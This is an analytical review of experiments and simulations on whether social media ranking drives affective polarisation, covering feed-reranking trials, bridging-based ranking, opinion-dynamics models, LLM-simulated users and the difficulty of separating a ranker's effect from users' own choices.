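Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested what happens when people see more or less political hostility. *Science* published the final version in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that could change X's ranked feed before they saw it. The method doesn't need the platform's cooperation, which is rare according to *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from CSMaP, a New York University research centre.

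The extension left feeds alone for three days and then changed them for seven. It scored posts in three steps.

1. A small language model picked out the political posts, which made up about a third of what participants saw.
2. A larger one, GPT-3.5, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post. They covered dislike of opposing partisans, support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates or partisan violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties, distrust of people in general, reluctance to have contact with opponents, and biased judgement of politicised facts.
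3. The number of yeses gave the score, and a post with four or more counted as hostile.

A post with a simple insult might score only 1 and keep its place in the feed. A post that insults the other party, dismisses its figures as lies, rejects any compromise and urges readers to drop friends who vote for it would probably score at least 4. About a tenth of all posts in participants' feeds reached that threshold.

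Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved each hostile post down by its position × its score × 10 places. A post in third place with a score of 5 dropped 150 places, and half the participants saw fewer than 95 posts a day. In the other experiment, the extension added hostile posts that X had recently recommended to other participants on the same political side.

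| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Average posts moved or added per day | 85 moved down | 11 added |
| Hostile posts seen, compared with controls | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after (95% confidence interval) | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
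| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Random assignment means each comparison measures a causal effect, and testing both directions helps to show what produced it. If altering the feed had itself changed people's feelings, for example by making the posts less relevant, both groups would probably have moved the same way. Using two separate samples also makes a chance result less likely. Each result the day after only just passes the usual test of significance, but if hostile posts had no effect, the chance of both groups shifting this far in the expected directions would be about 1 in 3,000.

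Adding posts had about as large an effect as moving them down, although it changed exposure only a quarter as much. The added posts may have had a stronger effect because the extension drew them from the 100 highest-scoring posts available. But the estimates are too imprecise to confirm Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that increases in exposure might matter more than decreases. An effect of 0.03 degrees for each 1% change in exposure would give +2.7 degrees for moving posts down and −0.7 for adding them, and both values lie within the confidence intervals.

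The final survey measured warmth only towards the other party, which is one of the two components of affective polarisation. The effects on anger did not appear in that survey, so they were probably short-lived.

### Bridging-based ranking

Bridging-based ranking favours posts likely to appeal to people on both sides of a divide. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a longer experiment by Jonathan Stray and a large team, based several of its feeds on this approach. It ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and used a browser extension to change feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit. The team randomly assigned 9,386 US users to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which it had selected through a competition among researchers.

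The "Diverse Approval" feed came closest to the basic idea. A language model rated from 1 to 5 how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. The lower of the two ratings became the post's bridging score, and a post needed at least 3 to qualify. For example, a ranker that added the two ratings would treat a post rated 5 for Republicans and 2 for Democrats the same as one rated 3 and 4, since both total 7. Their bridging scores are 2 and 3, so only the second qualifies. X's Community Notes, which add context to misleading posts, rely on a similar principle but use ratings by real people. This feed used a model's guesses, which the team had not systematically validated.

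Two other feeds defined bridging by how people write. Google's Perspective software scored posts and comments for reasoning, curiosity, compassion, respect, shared interests and personal stories. Both feeds moved high-scoring items up, and one also moved insults, threats, moral outrage and similar content down. A post can score well by this definition without appealing to both sides, for instance if it shows compassion only for one party's supporters.

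### Results from five feeds

The table shows each feed's effect on polarisation in standard deviations and on active time in minutes per day. A dagger marks effects significant at the 5% level.

| Feed | What it changed | Polarisation | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved toxic ones down | −0.042† | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
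| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones rated as appealing to both parties | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, as reported | | −0.027† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

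The polarisation index combines warmth towards each party with comfort about having friends in it. All five estimates are negative, but only two are significant. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's own summary, states that the data can't distinguish the feeds from one another. The overall effect would move someone from the 50th percentile of polarisation to about the 49th.

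The gap in warmth between the parties fell by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. The change in this part of the index isn't significant at the 5% level by itself, as its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1. About half of the change in the index seems to come from people feeling cooler towards their own side, so a fall in affective polarisation doesn't necessarily mean people like their opponents much more.

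The overall figures for time, including the reported rise of 0.32 minutes, may mistakenly cover only the two Perspective feeds. They match the paper's combined figures for those feeds to within 0.001 minutes on every platform, and the simple average of the five separate effects on X is only +0.13 minutes. The plan in the trial registry (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) defined active time as the total across the three platforms. That total fell by 0.19 minutes a day, which isn't significant at the 5% level. The evidence that such feeds needn't reduce engagement much is stronger than the evidence that they increase it.

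The plan listed ten primary outcomes, and six showed no significant change:

- mental wellbeing
- support for partisan violence
- beliefs about how far the other side supports violence
- empathy with the other side
- political knowledge
- negative emotions while reading the feed

The analysis combined two more outcomes, meaningful connections and other experiences on the platforms, into a single index. The index worsened by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The remaining two outcomes were affective polarisation and social media use. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

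If the feeds had no effect, at least one of ten independent outcomes would still pass the 5% test about 40% of the time. The polarisation result is more convincing because all five estimates are in the same direction and because Piccardi and colleagues found a similar effect.

### Years of polarisation

Affective polarisation in the US has risen by about 0.6 degrees a year over the past four decades. Stray's team therefore describes a fall of 1.5 degrees as reversing about two and a half years of this rise. Piccardi and colleagues equate their two effects with 3 and 3.6 years of it.

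These comparisons help readers picture how large a degree is, but they don't show that social media caused several years' worth of the increase. A change to feeds could lower polarisation even if something else had raised it.

Comparisons with the long-term trend can also make it seem that effects add up over time. If a week of fewer hostile posts offsets three years of the trend, a month doesn't necessarily offset twelve years. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people only the day after the experiment, so they couldn't tell whether the effect lasted. Stray's team ran its experiment for months without finding a larger effect, although it changed feeds in different ways. Its main estimate also combines a survey before the election with one in January, so it can't be used to tell whether the effect grew or faded between them.

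In its summary, the team nevertheless calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The experiment supports only the weaker claim that a small effect can occur during months of use. A review cited in the paper found that other attempts to reduce polarisation, mostly one-off interactions, lowered it by an average of 5.4 degrees, but expressed doubt that those effects would last.

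Comparing an effect with a national trend can also make a change among some users look like a change across the country. Suppose a new ranking lowered polarisation by 2 degrees among a fifth of adults and left everyone else unchanged. The national average would fall by 0.4 degrees, which is less than one year of the trend. The trend adds up to about 24 degrees over 40 years, so even a lasting fall of 1.5 degrees for everyone would reverse only about 6% of it.

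### From hostile posts to engagement ranking

These experiments support the claim that hostile political posts affect people's feelings about the other party. They only indirectly test the claim that engagement ranking raises polarisation, because no participant used a feed without engagement ranking. The control groups saw the platforms' usual feeds, and the treated groups saw edited versions of them.

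We need to know how many hostile posts engagement ranking adds to connect the two claims. Milli and colleagues measured the extra hostility in Twitter's ranked feed in standard deviations, which can't be converted directly into Piccardi and colleagues' measure. Suppose 8% of posts in a chronological feed would be hostile by Piccardi and colleagues' definition, compared with the 10.6% they found in the ranked feed. Ranking would then add 2.6 percentage points.

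In the experiment that moved posts down, hostile posts fell by about 9.7 points and warmth towards the other party rose by 2.1 degrees, or about 0.2 degrees per point. In the experiment that added posts, hostile posts rose by about 2.4 points and warmth fell by 2.5 degrees, or about 1 degree per point. Engagement ranking would therefore lower warmth by about 0.6 degrees at the first rate and 2.6 degrees at the second. An effect near 0.6 degrees would be easy to miss, which might help explain why switching X's ranking on or off did not measurably change affective polarisation.

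It is also unclear which kinds of engagement favour hostile posts. Before the feeds changed, participants liked 4.6% of hostile posts, 5.2% of other political posts and 4.3% of non-political ones. Piccardi and colleagues argue that engagement ranking probably amplifies hostile posts because political posts get more engagement. But a ranker trained only on these likes would favour other political posts over hostile ones. A ranker trained on comments might do the opposite, since *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* found that posts about the other side attracted especially many comments and angry reactions.

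Outsiders can't fully replace a platform's ranker to test whether changing the ranking lowers polarisation. They lack access to the models that score posts and to the full set of posts the platform could have shown, according to *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to this kind of experiment.

### If everyone's feed changed

Stray's team expects the effect would be larger if a platform used one of these rankings for everyone. The extension worked only on computers, but most people use social media mainly on phones. People who become less polarised may also share less polarising material, and journalists and politicians may change what they post if constructive posts reach more people. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, that trials on individuals are poorly suited to measuring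 effects on a whole society.

A trial in Nigeria provides some evidence that effects can spread between users, although it did not alter the ranking. Ikhuoria, Orozco and Fraiberger (2026) sent videos of celebrities opposing ethnic hatred to randomly chosen X users from a group of 73,136 who had engaged with hate speech. Hate content fell by 2.5% to 5.5% during the 20-week campaign. When the videos reached more of a user's audience, that user's hateful posts got fewer reposts, even from people who had not received the videos. For the most exposed accounts, hateful reposts fell by more than half.

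Incentives for authors are harder to scale up. Mummalaneni (2026) tested the effects of boosting some people's content and points out that boosting everyone's equally would leave the order unchanged. A ranking that favours constructive posts changes the order at first, but if all authors became equally constructive, none would gain an advantage. An experiment that rewarded only a few authors could therefore misjudge the effect of rewarding them all.

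A simple calculation shows how much the prediction depends on feedback. Suppose the new ranking directly lowers the gap in warmth by 1.5 degrees. People then post less hostile material, which lowers the gap by a further fraction g of that amount, and each later round adds the same fraction of the one before. For g between −1 and 1, the total is

1.5 × (1 + g + g² + …) = 1.5/(1 − g)

| Feedback (g) | Total fall in the gap |
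|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.25 degrees |
| 0 | 1.5 degrees |
| 0.5 | 3 degrees |
| 0.9 | 15 degrees |

A negative g means people partly offset the change, perhaps by seeking out the hostile posts they no longer see. The experiments changed so few people's feeds that they mostly measure the direct effect and can't distinguish these cases.

A coevolutionary model could predict g only if researchers measured several things that most models assume:

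- how much each additional hostile post changes warmth, and how quickly the effect fades
- how much a change in warmth or exposure alters what people write and share
- how authors respond when the ranking gives their posts more or less reach
- how often people follow or unfollow accounts as a result
- how the ranker changes after training on the new behaviour

The model would also need a variable for warmth towards each party. Piccardi and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence on the first item, but their two estimates differ almost fivefold. Neither Piccardi's team nor Stray's reports whether participants changed whom they followed.

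Some of Stray's team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let Bluesky users choose or create feeds of this kind. Researchers can't estimate g just by comparing people who choose these feeds with people who don't, because the two groups may already differ. A better test would randomly assign the feeds to whole groups of connected users, so that many people would change feeds at the same time as their contacts.

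## Can the data tell the ranker's effect from other causes of polarisation?

Data on who follows whom and who agrees with whom can't show what a ranker did, because like-minded groups can form in several ways, some without a ranker. Switching the ranker on or off for people at random reveals its effect on them. To explain how the effect came about, researchers also need a record of what each person saw, which researchers outside the platforms rarely have.

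### One pattern, several causes

Suppose 90% of follows on a platform link people on the same political side. Users may have looked for like-minded accounts, or a similarity rule may have suggested those accounts. A learned ranker may have shown users posts that led them to follow the people who wrote them. Or people may have followed each other for other reasons and come to agree later. Statisticians call this an identification problem because several explanations fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

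Lucherini, Sun and colleagues, in *Studying the societal impact of recommender systems using simulation*, argue that studies of real platforms at one point in time can't separate the ranker's effect from other causes, because users and algorithms change together over long periods. Their example is a Facebook study that found the feed algorithm played a minimal role compared with users' own choices. The feed may have influenced those choices in earlier years. Lucherini and colleagues think people read more into such studies than the results can show, not that the studies are wrong.

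Data from two points in time can also be ambiguous. Suppose Ana is at +0.2 in January and doesn't follow Ben, who is at +0.6. By June she is also at +0.6 and follows him. At least two different histories are consistent with these observations.

| | Influence | Selective following |
|---|---|---|
| January | Ana is at +0.2 and doesn't follow Ben | Ana is at +0.2 and doesn't follow Ben |
| February | She follows Ben because a friend mentions him | A news event moves her to +0.6 |
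| March to May | Ben's posts gradually move her to +0.6 | She stays at +0.6 and doesn't follow Ben |
| June | She is at +0.6 and follows Ben | She is at +0.6 and follows Ben because he agrees with her |

A researcher with data only for January and June would see identical records for both histories. A survey in early March would distinguish them, because Ana follows Ben before she changes her mind in one history and afterwards in the other.

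On a platform that recommends posts by strangers, however, even the order of events can be misleading. Suppose the ranker starts showing Ben's posts to Ana in January. They persuade her by March, and she follows him in June. Her opinion changes before she follows him, as it does under selective following, but Ben's posts caused the change. Researchers would need a record of what she saw to detect this.

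### Sorting through wider contact

In *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022), Petter Törnberg proposes that digital media cause polarisation by bringing people into contact with others outside their local area, which leads their opinions to line up with their party's. This mechanism requires neither a ranker nor isolation from opponents.

Komuro's *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics* (2025) sets out the model's equations and adds an epidemic. Each person belongs permanently to one of two parties and starts with random opinions on several topics.

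1. Pick a random person and assemble a group as large as her circle of contacts. A fraction γ of the group comes from the whole population and the rest from her own contacts.
2. Choose one member of the group, with probability proportional to similarityʰ. Similarity is (c × same party + number of shared opinions)/(c + number of topics), where "same party" is 1 or 0.
3. She copies one of the opinions on which they differ.

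Komuro uses five topics and c = 2, so someone in an agent's own party who shares three of the agent's opinions has a similarity of 5/7, and someone in the other party who shares four has 4/7. Komuro sets h = 32, which makes the first person about 1,260 times as likely to influence the agent. In practice, the agent copies the most similar person available.

Polarisation in the model is the average share of opinions that members of the same party have in common, minus the average share for members of different parties. If these shares are 80% and 20%, polarisation is 0.6.

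When people meet only their neighbours, each area develops its own mixture of opinions, and many disagreements cut across party lines. When they can meet anyone, they find people more like themselves, and opinions across the whole population begin to follow party. Walsh (2022), in *Science Corner*, reran Törnberg's published code and found very little sorting with local contacts alone, but a lot when distant people replaced half or all of the local ones. In Komuro's simulations of 1,000 people, polarisation also rose once γ passed a threshold. According to Komuro, Törnberg's result requires strong homophily.

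Sorting can occur without any change in the spread of opinions. If two parties are the same size and support for a policy goes from half of each party to everyone in one and nobody in the other, overall support is still 50% and the variance is unchanged. The model also doesn't represent how people feel about either party. Törnberg links its sorting to affective polarisation through other research, which suggests that people dislike opponents more when more of their differences line up with party.

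Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one is a poor test of this mechanism, because both let people read posts from far outside their local area, so both groups could become equally sorted. The earlier finding that leaving Facebook reduced polarisation fits Törnberg's model better, though people who leave lose much more than distant contacts. A ranker that recommends strangers could also strengthen the mechanism by raising γ, in which case the ranker and wider contact would not be separate causes.

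Other mechanisms can produce sorting. *Attraction by pairwise coherence explains the emergence of ideological sorting* (2023) attributes it mainly to people preferring members of their own group whose opinions fit together politically, such as support for both lower taxes and stricter immigration rules. When the researchers compared their model with data, they found signs of this preference in political attitudes but not on topics people don't consider political. A general preference for similar people doesn't obviously explain that difference, so comparing topics can help separate mechanisms that produce the same result.

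### Weak preferences in online communities

Törnberg (2025), in *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences*, adapts Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation. The adapted model places 100 people, each with one of two fixed opinions, in 20 online communities. At each step, a random person meets ten members of her community and moves to another if too few of them agree with her. The communities become almost completely segregated by opinion even if people require only 10% to 12% of those they meet to agree with them.

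Such a low requirement is enough because each departure from the minority makes the next one more likely. In an evenly mixed community, the chance that none of ten people agrees with a given member is about 0.1%, and the chance that at most one agrees is 1.1%. If members leave when at most one agrees, and the community happens to tip to 70:30, someone in the minority has a 15% chance of leaving each time the model picks her, compared with about 0.01% for someone in the majority.

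Despite the paper's title, people in the model have a weak preference for agreement, since they leave when they find almost none. The model therefore shows only that a weak preference can be enough to cause segregation. A similarity rule could reduce segregation here, because fewer people in the minority would leave if the platform showed them more posts by the few who agree with them.

Törnberg doesn't expect the same cascade in follow networks such as X, because unfollowing one account doesn't make other users more likely to unfollow theirs. The model is more relevant to forums and chat groups.

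### Language models as users

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model. The users' age, party, religion and other characteristics came from a US election survey. In each of 10,000 steps, a random user could write a post about a news headline, repost something or follow someone. Each user's feed contained five posts from accounts they followed and five widely reposted posts from accounts they didn't follow.

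The users mostly followed their own side. Larooij and Törnberg measured this with the E–I index, which is the number of links between groups minus the number within groups, divided by all links. It averaged −0.84 over five runs, so 8% of links were between groups. The most-followed tenth of users had 75% to 80% of all followers. Users with stronger partisan views had slightly more followers (correlation 0.11).

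They then tested six changes that other researchers had proposed:

| Change | Main results |
|---|---|
| Show strangers' posts newest first | No fall in like-minded follows; the top user's followers fell from 203 to 56; stronger link between partisanship and influence |
| Show fewer widely reposted posts | Attention somewhat more equal; no measurable effect on like-minded follows |
| Show more posts by the other party | Little effect |
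| Favour posts showing empathy and reasoning | Links between groups rose from 8% to 13%; weaker link between partisanship and influence; attention slightly less equal |
| Hide repost and follower counts | More follows and reposts; little effect on who followed whom |
| Hide biographies | Little effect |

The rise to 13% corresponds to an average index of −0.74, but one of the five runs without any changes also scored −0.74, so the benefit is small and uncertain.

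Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. The original version of their simulated platform doesn't fully support this, because half of each feed consisted of popular posts by strangers. The version that showed strangers' posts newest first is a better test. Users there still followed people on their own side, so like-minded networks don't require engagement ranking in this simulation.

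They also describe their results as upper bounds on what such changes could achieve, because they made the changes stronger than a real platform would. But the four changes to the feed affected only posts by strangers, which made up half of it. The other half still came from accounts the user followed, so changing the whole feed might have had a larger effect. The simulation also left each user's party and ideology fixed, so it can show how like-minded networks form but not whether those networks make anyone more extreme.

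### Are language models good stand-ins for people?

A language model chose whom each simulated user followed after reading a description of that user that included their party. Its choices may fit that description more consistently than a real Democrat's or Republican's would, so the like-minded network could partly reflect stereotypes. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns with two other language models, but all three could reproduce the same stereotypes. The researchers acknowledge the risk of bias. Citing their own review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), they also say that such simulations are even harder to fit to data than conventional ones.

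Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, cite evidence that language models' answers vary less than people's and can change when researchers repeat a test. They gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real posts, tested ways of increasing engagement with news, and compared some of the results with an experiment on people. Adding news posts had effects in the same direction as in that experiment, and of similar size once they allowed for how much news each study added.

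The largest effect in the simulations, which came from the position of news posts, has no such support. When two added news posts were in random positions, simulated users engaged with news 0.23 times per step. When the two posts were in first and third place, they engaged with it 1.62 times per step, and news received 41% of all their engagement. People also pay more attention to posts at the top, but the size of the simulated effect may partly reflect how a language model processes 40 posts at once. The human experiment can't show whether it does, because it tested only the addition of news.

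Matching people's behaviour on one outcome also doesn't validate a simulation for others. Li and colleagues measured engagement with news, which is weak evidence of whether simulated users would change their political opinions as people do.

### Fitting an opinion model to data

Another way to make models more realistic is to estimate their rules from records of real behaviour. The usual method is to run a simulation many times with different settings and keep the settings that produce summary statistics, such as averages and variances, closest to those in the data. The likelihood-based alternative is to choose the settings that make the recorded events most probable.

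Lenti, Monti and De Francisci Morales (2023), in *Likelihood-Based Methods Improve Parameter Estimation in Opinion Dynamics Models*, compared the two on a bounded-confidence model. When two people meet, the chance that they move closer together is

1/[1 + exp(−16 × (ε − gap))]

where the gap is the distance between their opinions and ε is their tolerance. The chance is one half when the gap equals ε and falls quickly as the gap grows.

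Suppose a researcher observes two meetings. A pair 0.2 apart move closer, and a pair 0.5 apart don't. The likelihood of a given tolerance is the probability of the first result multiplied by the probability of the second:

| Tolerance (ε) | Pair 0.2 apart move closer | Pair 0.5 apart don't | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| 0.35 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

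The best estimate is 0.35, halfway between the two gaps. With thousands of meetings, a computer does the same calculation for all of them and searches for the best value.

Lenti and colleagues simulated populations of 100 people with known tolerances, then tried to estimate those tolerances from the simulated data. On a scale from 0 to 0.5, the median error was 0.013 with the likelihood method and 0.040 with the simulation method. The likelihood method was usually faster. It also worked when the data included only meetings that changed opinions, or only rough signs of people's opinions, such as the hashtags they use.

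These tests were easier than working with real data, because both methods assumed the same model that had generated the data. On a real platform, nobody knows the correct update rule. If a researcher assumes bounded confidence but people's opinions move away from those they disagree with, the method will still produce a value for ε, but that value won't describe how people behave.

Unobserved exposure causes a further problem. When Lenti and colleagues hid the meetings that changed nobody's opinion, their method could fill the gap because it assumed that every pair was equally likely to meet. A ranker breaks this assumption by deciding which posts people see. For example, two users might leave the same record of reposts for different reasons:

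| | Selective user, balanced feed | Open-minded user, one-sided feed |
|---|---|---|
| Allies' posts shown | 100 | 100 |
| Opponents' posts shown | 100 | 10 |
| Chance of reposting an ally's post | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of reposting an opponent's post | 2% | 20% |
| Expected reposts of allies | 20 | 20 |
| Expected reposts of opponents | 2 | 2 |

A researcher who assumed the feeds were balanced would conclude that both users are ten times as likely to repost an ally's post as an opponent's. For the second user, the whole difference comes from the feed. A longer record wouldn't help, because both repost counts would grow in proportion. Recording what the users saw would solve the problem, as would showing them a random selection of posts for a while. Chavalarias and colleagues also used retweets for their calibration, so Twitter's ranker may have influenced the behaviour they attribute to users.

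Lenti and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, despite all the data from social media, researchers were no closer to understanding how people form opinions than they had been 20 years earlier. Starnini and colleagues are more positive, arguing that even indirect or biased data have allowed better tests of models.

### When one line of code reverses the result

In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) criticise simulations of recommenders for measuring different things under the same name and describing their methods too vaguely. They compare four studies of filter bubbles. Two attribute the bubbles to the feedback loop between users and algorithms, and the other two to users' own preferences. But some measure whether each person's choices become narrower, and others measure whether people become more alike.

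How widely each person reads and how much people's reading differs can move in opposite directions, so the two can't be used interchangeably as measures of a "filter bubble". Suppose one person reads only about sport and another only about cooking. If a recommender leads both to read about sport, cooking and films, each reads more widely, but their reading becomes more alike.

Winecoff and colleagues also spent months replicating a 2018 simulation by Chaney and colleagues, although the published description was detailed. The 2018 study paired each user with the most similar other user and measured how much their choices overlapped. It compared several recommenders with an ideal one that always had access to users' true preferences.

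Chaney and colleagues formed the pairs using each recommender's own estimate of users' preferences. By this measure, all the recommenders made users more alike than the ideal one did. In their first replication attempt, Winecoff and colleagues instead paired users by their true preferences. This changed one line among hundreds, but two standard types of recommender now made users less alike than the ideal one did.

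Winecoff and colleagues consider both definitions reasonable. However, a recommender's estimates depend partly on clicks on items it recommended, so pairing users by those estimates may select people whom the recommender has already made more alike.

Some of these problems have become easier to avoid. The same research group released T-RECS, free software with standard components for simulating users, items and algorithms. *Multistakeholder Impacts of Profile Portability in a Recommender Ecosystem* (2026) lists five other simulation environments that researchers have used. Larooij and Törnberg published their code, and Walsh reran Törnberg's earlier model for a blog post. Some simulations also use more realistic recommenders. *De-sounding echo chambers*, for example, combines machine learning on behavioural data with established recommendation methods.

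Researchers still have no standard measure of polarisation. Shared code can't solve the identification problem, because two teams can get the same result from a model that misrepresents how people respond to their feeds.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

Törnberg doubts that science can ever fully settle whether social media causes polarisation. In an interview (Hendrix, 2022, *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*), he compares the question to the old debate about television and violence, since nobody can observe the same society without its media. It is easier to find out what a particular ranker does to its current users.

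The table below compares a similarity rule, a learned ranker and "user choice alone" as explanations for polarisation. In the third, people separate through their own follows and reading, and the ranking has no effect. More than one cause may operate at once, for example if users look for allies and a ranker also shows them opponents' posts that provoke them.

The clearest way to tell a learned ranker from a similarity rule is to change the training target, which only the ranker has. The accounts people follow can also distinguish them. In the X experiment, people whom the researchers switched to the ranked feed followed a larger number of conservative accounts but not of liberal ones. Neither user choice alone nor a similarity rule that treats both sides alike easily explains this.

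Opinions measured after researchers switch the ranker off are harder to interpret, because if they don't change, the ranker may have had a lasting effect or no effect. Researchers would therefore need to start with people who haven't used the ranker, switch it on for a random half, and later switch it off for some of that half.

Pappalardo and colleagues point out that people in a control group also respond to the choices of people in the treatment group. Ideally, these tests too would therefore assign whole groups of connected users to each version of the feed.

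| Test | User choice alone | Similarity rule | Learned ranker | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of opponents' hostile posts in the feed, compared with all posts the platform could have shown | Same | Lower | Higher if such posts draw the predicted engagement, otherwise the same or lower | All candidate posts, the posts shown, and labels for hostility and political side |
| New follows after randomly switching the ranking on | No difference from the control group | More like-minded accounts on both sides | More of whichever accounts the ranker promotes, including opponents or mainly one side | Dated lists of follows before and after, and records of posts and accounts shown |
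| Opinions after switching the ranking on and then off | No difference from the control group at any stage | Any shift caused by like-minded posts fades, unless new follows or convictions sustain it | Any shift fades or lasts, and its direction depends on which posts the ranker had favoured | Repeated surveys before, during and after, plus follows and posts seen |
| Changing the training target, for example from replies to ratings of whether a post was worthwhile | No effect on follows or opinions | No change in the feed | Different posts rise after retraining, and follows and opinions may change | The platform's cooperation, two rankers trained on the same records, random assignment, and data on posts seen, follows and opinions |
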